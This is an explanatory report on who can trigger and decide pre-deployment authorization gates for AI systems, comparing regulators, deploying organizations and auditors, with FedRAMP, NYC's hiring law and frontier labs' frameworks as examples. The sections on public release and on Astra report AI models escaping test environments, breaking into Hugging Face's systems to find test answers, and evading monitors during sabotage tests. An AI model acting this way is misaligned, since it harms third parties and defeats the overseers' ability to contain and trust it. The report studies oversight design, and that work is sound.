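# Who may initiate an authorization gate before an AI system is deployed: regulators, deploying organizations and independent auditors compared

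## The separate powers inside an authorization gate

An authorization gate is a checkpoint before deployment at which a named party can permit, limit or refuse the use of an AI system. Deployment means putting the system into use within one organization, with a few selected partners or for the public. For example, a hospital has a gate if doctors may not use a diagnostic model until the medical director signs off on it, and a country has one if its law keeps a product off the market until a public agency approves it.

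Three kinds of body take part in an authorization gate. A deploying organization puts the system into use. A regulator is a public body with legal power over deployment. An independent auditor is an outside body, neither the system's developer nor the state, that examines a system or an organization against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Control of the gate is usually shared, because a gate consists of six powers that different parties can hold.

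*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for organizations that deploy AI agents, describes a fictional banking group that wants an assistant to explain clients' bills and arrange payments. The first power is to trigger the gate, that is, to start it for a particular system. The bank's service owner does this by proposing the assistant, though elsewhere a legal condition may do it. The second is to set the standard. Lawmakers supply part of it and the bank adds its own requirements, for instance that the payment system must reject any change of payee after the client has approved. The third is to produce evidence, which engineers and security staff do by testing the assembled assistant. The fourth is to judge that evidence against the standard, which falls to domain experts and the compliance office. The fifth is to decide, and the bank's deployment authority authorizes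 engineering and testing but no deployment yet. The sixth is to enforce or reopen the decision. The bank can suspend the assistant, and it has to repeat some of the checks if it connects a new source of bills.

This bank holds nearly all of the six powers itself, but they can be divided. A regulator could take over the decision and leave the testing to the bank, or an auditor could judge the evidence while the bank's board decides. Initiating a gate only starts the process, so a party with that power may have no say in what follows.

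The power to set the standard is separate from the power to produce evidence, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve numbers. A calculation in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), another proposed method for deciding on deployments, shows the difference. If a system shows no failures in *n* independent trials that resemble its real work, its true failure rate is below 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*) with confidence *c*. At 95% confidence, 299 trials without a failure put the rate below 1 in 100, but putting it below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. Whether 299 such trials are enough for the system to pass therefore depends on the tolerable failure rate, which someone must choose. Srivastava wants that choice made before the test, so that nobody can fit it to the result.

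### Developers and deploying organizations

The developer builds a model or system, and the deploying organization puts it into use. A company that releases its own chatbot to the public is both, while a city office that buys a screening tool from a vendor is only the deploying organization. Cuneo and colleagues assume that the European arm of their bank both uses the assistant and offers it under its own name, so the bank has to check its duties in both roles under the EU's AI Act.

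The roles can also shift over time. A deploying organization that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own data, becomes a developer of the resulting system, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observed in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). The agency had asked for public comments on who should answer for AI systems and found good reasons on both sides. Developers make the critical early choices and know things about the model that no one else does, while deploying organizations choose the setting, which shapes the harm. The same language model can power an assistant that only reads records or an agent with authority to change them. A gate at the developer's release and a gate at deployment therefore examine different things, and approval at the first is weak evidence that the system should pass the second.

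### FedRAMP: one scheme, two decisions

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration (GSA), is the US scheme for clearing cloud services, including cloud-based AI tools, for use by federal agencies. It is a useful example because its rules assign almost all of the six powers to named parties, and because it recently had to correct a misunderstanding about who decides.

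For years, FedRAMP issued a "FedRAMP authorization". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people mistook this for an acceptance of risk on behalf of the whole government, which it never was. Under the Consolidated Rules for 2026, in effect since 4 July 2026, the program issues a "certification" instead, and only agencies' decisions are called "authorization". FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, and each agency then authorizes its own information system that uses the service.

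The cloud provider triggers the first decision and must submit the application itself. FedRAMP (2026) no longer lets the firms that test a service apply for the provider, because that had caused confusion about who was responsible for the application's contents. The provider must first be listed on the program's public marketplace. It then supplies a package of security information that it has checked within the previous seven days and, for every class of certification above the entry level, an independent assessment no more than three months old.

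Private firms recognized by FedRAMP do the testing. The provider hires and pays them so that taxpayers don't bear the cost of the first assessment, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*. In the main route, where the program itself completes the official assessment, assessors still verify the provider's practices and explain their findings, but they "no longer make overall recommendations for Certification", according to the assessors' edition of FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. FedRAMP judges the evidence they produce, which shifts much of the responsibility to a small staff. A ProPublica investigation counted roughly two dozen remaining employees and an annual budget of $10 million, and former staff told its reporters that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that oversight is now stronger than it used to be.

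OMB's *M-24-15 Section VII. Roles and Responsibilities* assigns the setting of FedRAMP's requirements to a board of up to seven senior officials and experts from federal agencies. (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that directs how agencies manage themselves.) The requirements must be consistent with standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The board does not decide individual cases. In the main route, the FedRAMP director signs the authorization. Under OMB's *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process*, the director determines what risk is acceptable for the FedRAMP label, while each agency's authorizing official determines what risk is acceptable for the agency.

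That official, a senior person who formally assumes responsibility for running a system at a given level of risk, makes the second decision. The agency first describes the work it needs the service for, the users and the information involved. It then compares certified services, configures one and tests its own configuration before the official signs. Under FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, the signature should cover a stated use with stated restrictions. Congress requires the agency to presume that the assessment in the provider's package is adequate, so the agency may not simply restart the security review. FedRAMP (2026) also forbids it to demand further material unless the head of the agency, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies the program. The presumption applies only to the evidence, and the official still decides whether to authorize the service. The Department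 of Veterans Affairs told its staff in its *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification Memo* (2026) that even a certified cloud service must meet the department's own authorization requirements before it goes into operation.

| Power | FedRAMP's certification of a service (main route) | An agency's authorization of its own system |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The cloud provider, by applying | The agency, by planning a use |
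| Set the standard | The FedRAMP board, in line with NIST standards | The agency, which selects and tailors NIST controls |
| Produce evidence | The provider and the assessor it pays | The provider's package, plus the agency's tests of its own set-up |
| Judge the evidence | FedRAMP staff | The agency, which must presume the package adequate |
| Decide | The FedRAMP director | The agency's authorizing official |
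| Enforce or reopen | FedRAMP, by revoking the certification | The authorizing official, by rescinding the authorization |

Strictly, only the right-hand column describes an authorization gate for a deployment. Certification makes a service eligible and establishes what agencies may rely on, but it does not by itself authorize any system to go live.

### Evaluations, audit reports, licences and recalls

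Several other procedures look like gates and lack one or more of the six powers.

An evaluation measures what a system does. It is part of a gate only if someone with the power to refuse deployment has to take the result into account. The hard case is an alarming result that nobody has to act on, and US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 creates something close to it. The director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for the cyber capabilities of AI models and determines which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they are first released to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one office both writes the standard and applies it. More important here, the director's finding leads only to a request for access.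 The director holds two of the six powers, but not the power to decide on release.

Recent proposals for formal deployment authorization require the same separation inside an organization. Srivastava keeps the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision in three separate records, so that passing a test cannot by itself count as approval to deploy. The decision record includes a named authorizer and an expiry date. Cuneo and colleagues list technical support, legal permission and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk, and add that "none of these conditions establishes the others." Neither scheme is established practice, and neither has an empirical record of improving decisions, though the logical distinction between these conditions does not depend on one.

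An audit report goes further than an evaluation because it contains a conclusion. AI audits still "produce reports, not licenses", according to *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), which argues for a machine-readable certificate that would permit a specific use. The distinction between a report and a license weakens when officials rely on the auditor's recommendation. Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of cloud services for sensitive government data, went through an older FedRAMP process in which an agency authorizes the product first and the program reviews it afterwards. Microsoft hired two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos says that it stands by its official assessment and recommendation.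 If the reviewer's account is right, the government had received both a favourable report and private reservations about the same product, and was not bound to act on either.

A company licence applies to the company rather than to a particular system. For example, FedRAMP's recognition of an assessor lets the firm do assessments, but it doesn't clear any of the services the firm examines, and FedRAMP can revoke it for breaches of the rules (FedRAMP, 2026). Certificates for a company's management of AI are harder to classify, because the procedures the auditor certifies may include a gate. Under Saparning's test, such a certificate covers whether the company followed the right procedures, not whether a particular system may run in a particular place. An auditor who certifies a bank's approval process has approved only that process, and the bank still decides about each assistant.

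A recall withdraws a system that is already in use. It requires no earlier permission, so it can exist where there was never a gate. Reopening a decision, the sixth power, can also take the form of a recall. Normally a gate comes before deployment and a recall after it, but GCC High was deployed while it was still under review. The Justice Department authorized the product for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP's review began that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data along its route and, by their account, never got adequate ones. Microsoft says that no standard for such diagrams existed and that it provided comprehensive documentation. The review took nearly five years, during which the rules allowed other agencies to deploy the product, and they did. By late 2024 the reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security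 posture". FedRAMP authorized it anyway, with a warning to prospective users, largely because it was already in use across Washington, ProPublica found. Although the review was formally a checkpoint before approval, a refusal would have worked much like a recall for the agencies already using the product.

### Accountability

When several parties share the powers, it is harder to say who must answer for a bad decision. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a legislature or a superior in the same office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

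For any gate, one can ask of each of the six powers who used it, which forum that party must explain itself to, whether the forum can obtain and judge the facts, and what it can do if the party used the power badly. Whether anyone also owes compensation is a separate matter of liability law. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* states that accountability "basically takes place ex post", whereas a gate operates before deployment. The forum will therefore mostly judge a decision from what the parties wrote down when they made it, which is a practical reason to name the decider and record the reasons at the time.

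FedRAMP's current rules handle the first of these questions fairly well. The provider is responsible for the accuracy of everything in its package, including what an assessor or adviser contributed, and the authorizing official is responsible for the risk that the agency takes on. Consequences are less consistent. In the GCC High review, Microsoft had to explain itself through years of questions from FedRAMP, which reached an unflattering judgement. By then, though, refusing authorization, the one sanction that mattered, would have hurt the agencies as well as the company. FedRAMP does use sanctions that have little effect on the government. In a July 2026 notice, FedRAMP (2026) named ten certified services whose providers had not answered its test emails, and gave the providers about two weeks to submit a corrective plan or lose their certification.

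## Ways a gate can be triggered, and what goes wrong with each

A cloud provider that wants federal customers has a strong reason to apply for FedRAMP certification. Most organizations with a risky AI system have no such reason to seek a review, so something else has to trigger the gate. The five possible triggers are a threshold fixed in law, an application by the organization, a review that a regulator opens on its own initiative (a call-in), an alert from an auditor or other outsider, and an internal rule. Each depends on someone knowing a relevant fact, and most failures happen because that person doesn't know it or chooses to keep quiet.

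### Thresholds fixed in law

A threshold triggers the gate whenever a system crosses a stated line. This works only if lawmakers know in advance which measurable property correlates with danger, the developer measures it honestly, and a regulator can check the result. For frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, the usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million, before the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

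*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this threshold was already out of date when the bill died. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a preview of o1 together with o1-mini, models that get better answers by spending more computation on each question. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold. The threshold would also catch more and more ordinary models as computing got cheaper. It is also disputable whether a developer should count failed training runs or the computation that produced artificial training data. These ambiguities give a developer room to stay just under the threshold, and a regulator who suspects this has to audit the training records. A secret threshold, like the one the NSA director sets for cyber capabilities, is harder to game, but developers can't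 tell when they have crossed it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger based on the company, such as its annual spending on AI research, which is harder to disguise than the size of one training run. This would identify the companies that the law covers, but an authorization gate also needs a rule for which of their systems must wait for approval.

### Self-classification in New York

A threshold can also be a written description, and then somebody has to decide whether a system fits it. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, leaves this decision to employers. It forbids them to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no limit on the bias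 an audit may find, so it does not forbid employers to use a tool that gets a bad result.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer can therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

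*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how this worked in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students trained by the researchers searched the public pages of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant would, spending at most 30 minutes on each employer. The employers were drawn at random from a list made up largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates. After checking, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

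About 95% of employers had no posted audit, but the data can't show how many of them broke the law. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is in breach. The researchers call this "null compliance". When the consumer group Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students submitted no applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

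The published audits also look suspiciously good. In US employment law, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the comparison group's rate is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail the test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit may be rational, since the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, while a published audit showing bias could become evidence in a discrimination suit.

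Enforcement did little to correct any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the city's record from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Even a careful review of posted audits, however, would not find an employer that had wrongly decided it didn't need one.

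### Applications and the party that knows more

When an application triggers the gate, the organization has to know that the rule covers it and come forward. It can avoid the gate by not applying, or gain an advantage by choosing when to apply and what evidence to submit.

Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a long-standing model, though it covers AI systems only where they process personal data. An organization must write an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. If the assessment indicates that the risk would stay high despite safeguards, the organization must consult the data protection authority before it begins. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more if the case is complex, but its silence does not count as approval.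 It can also use its ordinary powers, which include banning the processing.

This trigger is weak because the organization grades its own remaining risk. Grading it "high" means a delay of up to 14 weeks, longer if the authority needs more information, and possibly a ban, while grading it "medium" lets the organization start without consulting the authority. Failing to consult when required can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the authority first has to discover that the grade was wrong.

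Even if nobody can sell without approval and nobody falsifies a test, the applicant's choice of when to submit can mislead the regulator, as Carpenter and Ting show in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). In their model, a firm has a private estimate of its product's quality, which is either high or low. In each round it can submit the product, withdraw it, or pay for another test whose result the regulator also sees. It can run at most two tests, and the regulator's standard is higher than the firm's.

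This example uses invented numbers that fit the model's conditions. A product's quality is its chance of passing a test. Strong and weak products are equally common, with initial quality estimates of 0.30 and 0.20, and each estimate counts as much as ten earlier trials. The regulator approves products if their expected quality is at least 0.32. Passing one test raises the estimate to 4/11, or about 0.36, for a strong product and to 3/11, or about 0.27, for a weak one. If firms submit both kinds at that point, the regulator sees the same record from each. Strong products pass more often, so they make up 60% of the submissions, and the average quality is about 0.33. The regulator therefore approves them all, including weak products that it would reject if it knew what the firm knows.

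Carpenter and Ting conclude that a regulator can deter the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. Making applications more expensive doesn't solve the problem, because a firm's willingness to pay makes its submission more credible, so the regulator accepts more often and more bad products get through. After short testing, the model predicts more bad approvals for firms with low testing costs, typically large ones, and after long testing it predicts more for smaller firms. Carpenter and Ting's data on US drug approvals fit these predictions, though the data are observational. Firms in the model also cannot go ahead without submitting anything, as employers in New York can. Where that option exists, a regulator learns even less from applications about the systems that are never submitted.

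Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, find that when information is costly enough, it is socially optimal to give the power to approve to the party that pays for the research rather than the party that judges the evidence. In their model, an "informer" pays for research to persuade an "evaluator" to approve an activity. They compare the outcomes with the statistician Abraham Wald's solution for a single decision-maker, who keeps testing while the evidence lies between two cut-offs, approves above the upper one and gives up below the lower one. The right cut-offs depend on what another test costs. An evaluator who doesn't pay for tests may hold out for more evidence than it is worth, and the informer may then abandon a good product.

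"Socially optimal" here means the highest sum of the two parties' payoffs, so harm to bystanders counts only if the evaluator's payoff includes it. A developer that wants to approve its own system on this ground would have to show that tests are expensive compared with the harm they could prevent and that the calculation includes people outside the company.

### Call-ins by a regulator

A call-in doesn't depend on the organization's candour. The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives an example of how a legislature can create one, although it concerns control over companies and assets rather than the deployment of AI. A minister may call in an acquisition if they reasonably suspect that it has happened or is being planned and that it may endanger national security. The review lasts 30 working days, which the minister can extend by 45. It can end in conditions, a prohibition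 or an order to undo the deal.

The minister has six months to call in an acquisition after learning of it and, in most cases, no more than five years after it takes place. This gives buyers a reason to notify even when the law doesn't require it, because notification sets a deadline for resolving the uncertainty. The Act also requires buyers to notify the minister of certain acquisitions in listed sensitive sectors, including AI, and any such deal completed without approval is legally void.

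A regulator can call in only the deployments it knows about. The sale of a company leaves evidence in contracts, share registers and press reports, but a developer can use a model internally without leaving any public trace. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find this problem in a US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let officials demand code, data and the model itself, but only if they already knew which companies to investigate. Call-in powers are also open to favouritism, since an official can target an unpopular company and leave its rival alone. The UK Act requires the minister to publish a statement on how the power will be used, and courts can review the decisions.

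### Alerts and internal rules

An alert can come from an auditor, an employee, a researcher or a customer. That person has to see the danger and know whom to tell, and the recipient has to be able to act. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a scientific panel can alert the European Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model. A company can prevent alerts by restricting outsiders' access or binding staff to secrecy. Competitors can abuse the channel by filing complaints, and a large number of weak alerts may hide a serious one. Even when a caller does everything right, the call can go to the wrong office, as New York's hotline shows.

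An internal rule relies on the people closest to the system. In *AI-GRACE*, for example, the bank's own rule requires it to repeat checks when it connects a new source of bills. Engineers will know about such a connection long before any regulator could. But they have to recognize that the rule covers it, and the managers who wrote the rule can waive or rewrite it when a launch is late.

### One hundred systems

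An example with invented figures shows why the choice matters. Suppose 100 systems are awaiting deployment and 20 of them are dangerous. A review costs $1 million and stops every dangerous system but no harmless ones. Each dangerous system deployed without review causes $20 million in expected harm.

Under self-classification, the developers of 8 dangerous systems ask for review, as do 4 overcautious developers of harmless ones. A legal threshold covers 15 dangerous systems and 30 harmless ones. A regulator with call-in power can review 20 systems, 12 of which turn out to be dangerous, and it spends another $10 million finding out what is being built.

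| Trigger | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems reviewed | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | 12 | 4 | 12 × 20 + 12 = 252 |
| Legal threshold | 5 | 30 | 5 × 20 + 45 = 145 |
| Call-in | 8 | 8 | 8 × 20 + 20 + 10 = 190 |

The threshold is the cheapest option here, although two-thirds of its reviews are wasted. This ranking depends on how much harm each missed system causes. At $4 million per missed system, self-classification would cost $60 million, call-in $62 million and the threshold $65 million. The ranking also depends on honest measurement. If the developers of three more dangerous systems reduce their training runs to stay below the threshold, the threshold option costs $202 million and call-in becomes the better choice.

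The triggers can also be combined. Suppose the regulator keeps the threshold and aims its call-ins at the 55 systems below it, reviewing 8 and finding 3 of the 5 dangerous ones. Two dangerous systems now go unreviewed, and the total cost falls to $103 million. The gain comes from reviewing systems the threshold misses, and would shrink if the regulator called in systems much like those the threshold already catches.

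### When public release is too late

Harm can begin before deployment, which the example does not allow for. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release" and a week later as an internal prototype that was "never intended for public release", so a gate triggered by public release would never have started for it.

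A gate at internal deployment would probably have missed it as well. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a working system available for use only within the organization that developed it, and they distinguish this from development. OpenAI's model was still being tested. The case is awkward because a later gate relies on evidence from such tests, and OpenAI ran them partly to learn which safeguards deployment would require. The testing therefore needed its own gate, where someone would ask whether the test environment could contain the model.

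Whoever ran such a gate would have had warnings to consider. In late May an internal team noticed agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's technical report. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed the routes it knew about, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems within days of the restart.

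The alert trigger had fired, but the people who received the alarm were free to carry on. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is still internal, so OpenAI can change it.

The law offers less help at this stage. Kwon and Casper found that the Risk Evaluation Act would be enforceable only against systems released outside the company. California's SB 53 does address internal use, but its application depends on whether that use is "extensive", a term it doesn't define. Compulsory incident reports come after the harm, and a break-in may not count as a reportable incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that only one of the EU AI Act's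 four kinds of "serious incident", serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly cover the Hugging Face case.

In the weeks after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A reviewer at a gate that early can examine the containment, the monitoring and the authority to stop a run, but can say little about whether the finished system will be safe in a hospital or a bank. The incident is a good argument for adding a gate before risky training and testing while keeping the one at deployment.

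### Starting the gate again after a change

An approval covers the system as the reviewer saw it. The developer may later train it further, connect it to new tools or give it more time to work on each task. Any of these can change the risk, so the gate also needs a trigger for reviews after the first.

The simplest trigger is an expiry date. New York's audits lapse after a year, so nobody has to judge when a new one is due, but a tool can change for months before then. The alternative is to specify which changes require a new assessment, but this again leaves companies to classify themselves. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's rules for the most capable models require a new assessment when capabilities change materially, but let the provider decide what counts as material. The problem is greatest for internal systems, because a company can adjust them continuously without ever issuing a new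 version.

A developer can also stay under a change threshold by releasing a series of small updates. Suppose a rule requires a new review whenever a model's score on some test rises by 10%. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, ten successive updates of 5% each would raise the score by 63% without a review. Comparing each version with the last one a reviewer approved would prevent this, because the second update would trigger a review.

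The rule also has to cover changes to the instructions and software around the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A trigger tied only to retraining would not apply if someone removed those protections from an approved model.

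## When the deploying organization authorizes its own system

A developer that releases its own model can hold all six powers of the gate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a document on how they use these powers for their most capable models. All three compare a model's abilities with thresholds for severe harm, but they differ in what triggers a review and how clearly they identify who decides.

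### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic conducts its main review every three to six months, publishing a Risk Report that covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. A release triggers a separate analysis only if Anthropic finds the new model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model already in internal use, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that it poses significantly greater risks.

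The company's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They "will make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and any deployment or development plans that follow from it.

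The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects part of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

The Trust can also demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, one is required only if the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their comments will usually arrive after the two executives have decided.

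### OpenAI's advisory group

At OpenAI, a planned deployment triggers the review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already addresses its risks. This includes every frontier model meant for outside release, powerful agents used only inside the company, and existing models that gain significant new features. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

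Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold, or asks for deeper study. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the protections insufficient.

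The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee is responsible for "accepting any residual risks and making deployment go/no-go decisions". Leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

### Google DeepMind's unnamed decider

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires an assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment if its capabilities have increased enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. "Early warning" evaluations test how close the model is to a set of dangerous capability levels. If the model reaches one, staff develop protections and assess the remaining risk. For the higher levels, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is acceptably safe.

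External deployment may then go ahead "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The framework doesn't identify that function. In its annual account of responsible AI work, Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases, but outsiders can't tell from the framework who sits on the forum or how it settles disagreements. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

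| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee | An "appropriate governance function" |
| What the board can do | Approve reports that depend on marginal risk; otherwise receive the decision | Review and reverse any decision | The framework gives it no stated role in individual releases |
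| Who can change the rules | The board, on a proposal from the two deciders and after consulting the Trust | The chief executive or a designee, on the advisory group's recommendation | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |

### A release that an internal gate delayed

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows that a company's own gate can disrupt its work. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced this conclusion and a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

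According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. It also began monitoring the models' reasoning and actions much more widely, which took extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored activity used. The pause overlapped with the company's response to the Hugging Face break-in, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

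By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence of Astra's hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it made Astra widely available, but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

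The published rule for a Critical model was stricter than what OpenAI says it did. Under the 2025 framework, the company was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it paused some work on Astra and let other work continue under new controls, and on 18 August it was still planning the update. OpenAI could argue that the new controls met the required standard, but the framework gives no outsider the power to decide whether that is right.

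OpenAI disclosed weaknesses that counted against release. When researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, it sometimes did so while carrying out sabotage tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company set this against other tests in which Astra respected safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. Reasonable people could weigh those results differently, but under the framework the decision was OpenAI's alone.

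In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, for defensive security work. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic's own gate therefore did not require the restriction, and the company could have dropped it without breaking the policy.

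### A test that went around the gate

An internal gate also fails if the people launching a system skip it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to Kevin Roose of The New York Times for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

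Microsoft described these as small tests, but the users were members of the public, so this was a deployment. Board review depended on the product team recognizing it as a deployment and telling the board. Google DeepMind's current framework is more explicit about small trials. The company may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk trial, such as one with a few trusted testers, but only if its governance function has accepted the remaining risk. In principle, this stops small trials from bypassing authorization, provided that someone reports them.

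### Federal agencies and high-impact AI

Most organizations that authorize AI systems did not build them. US federal agencies are a useful example because they must follow common rules but make the authorization decision themselves. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets extra requirements for "high-impact" uses of AI, where the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A tool used to help decide who receives a benefit would normally qualify, while one that summarizes meeting notes would not.

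The agency classifies its own uses. The memorandum lists purposes that are presumed to be high-impact, such as certain medical and law-enforcement uses, but an agency can conclude that a particular use on the list doesn't meet the definition, and it must document why. The presumption and the written record make this less open-ended than New York City's hiring law. The agency still has the same incentive to avoid the classification, because classifying a use as high-impact creates work for the office that wants the system.

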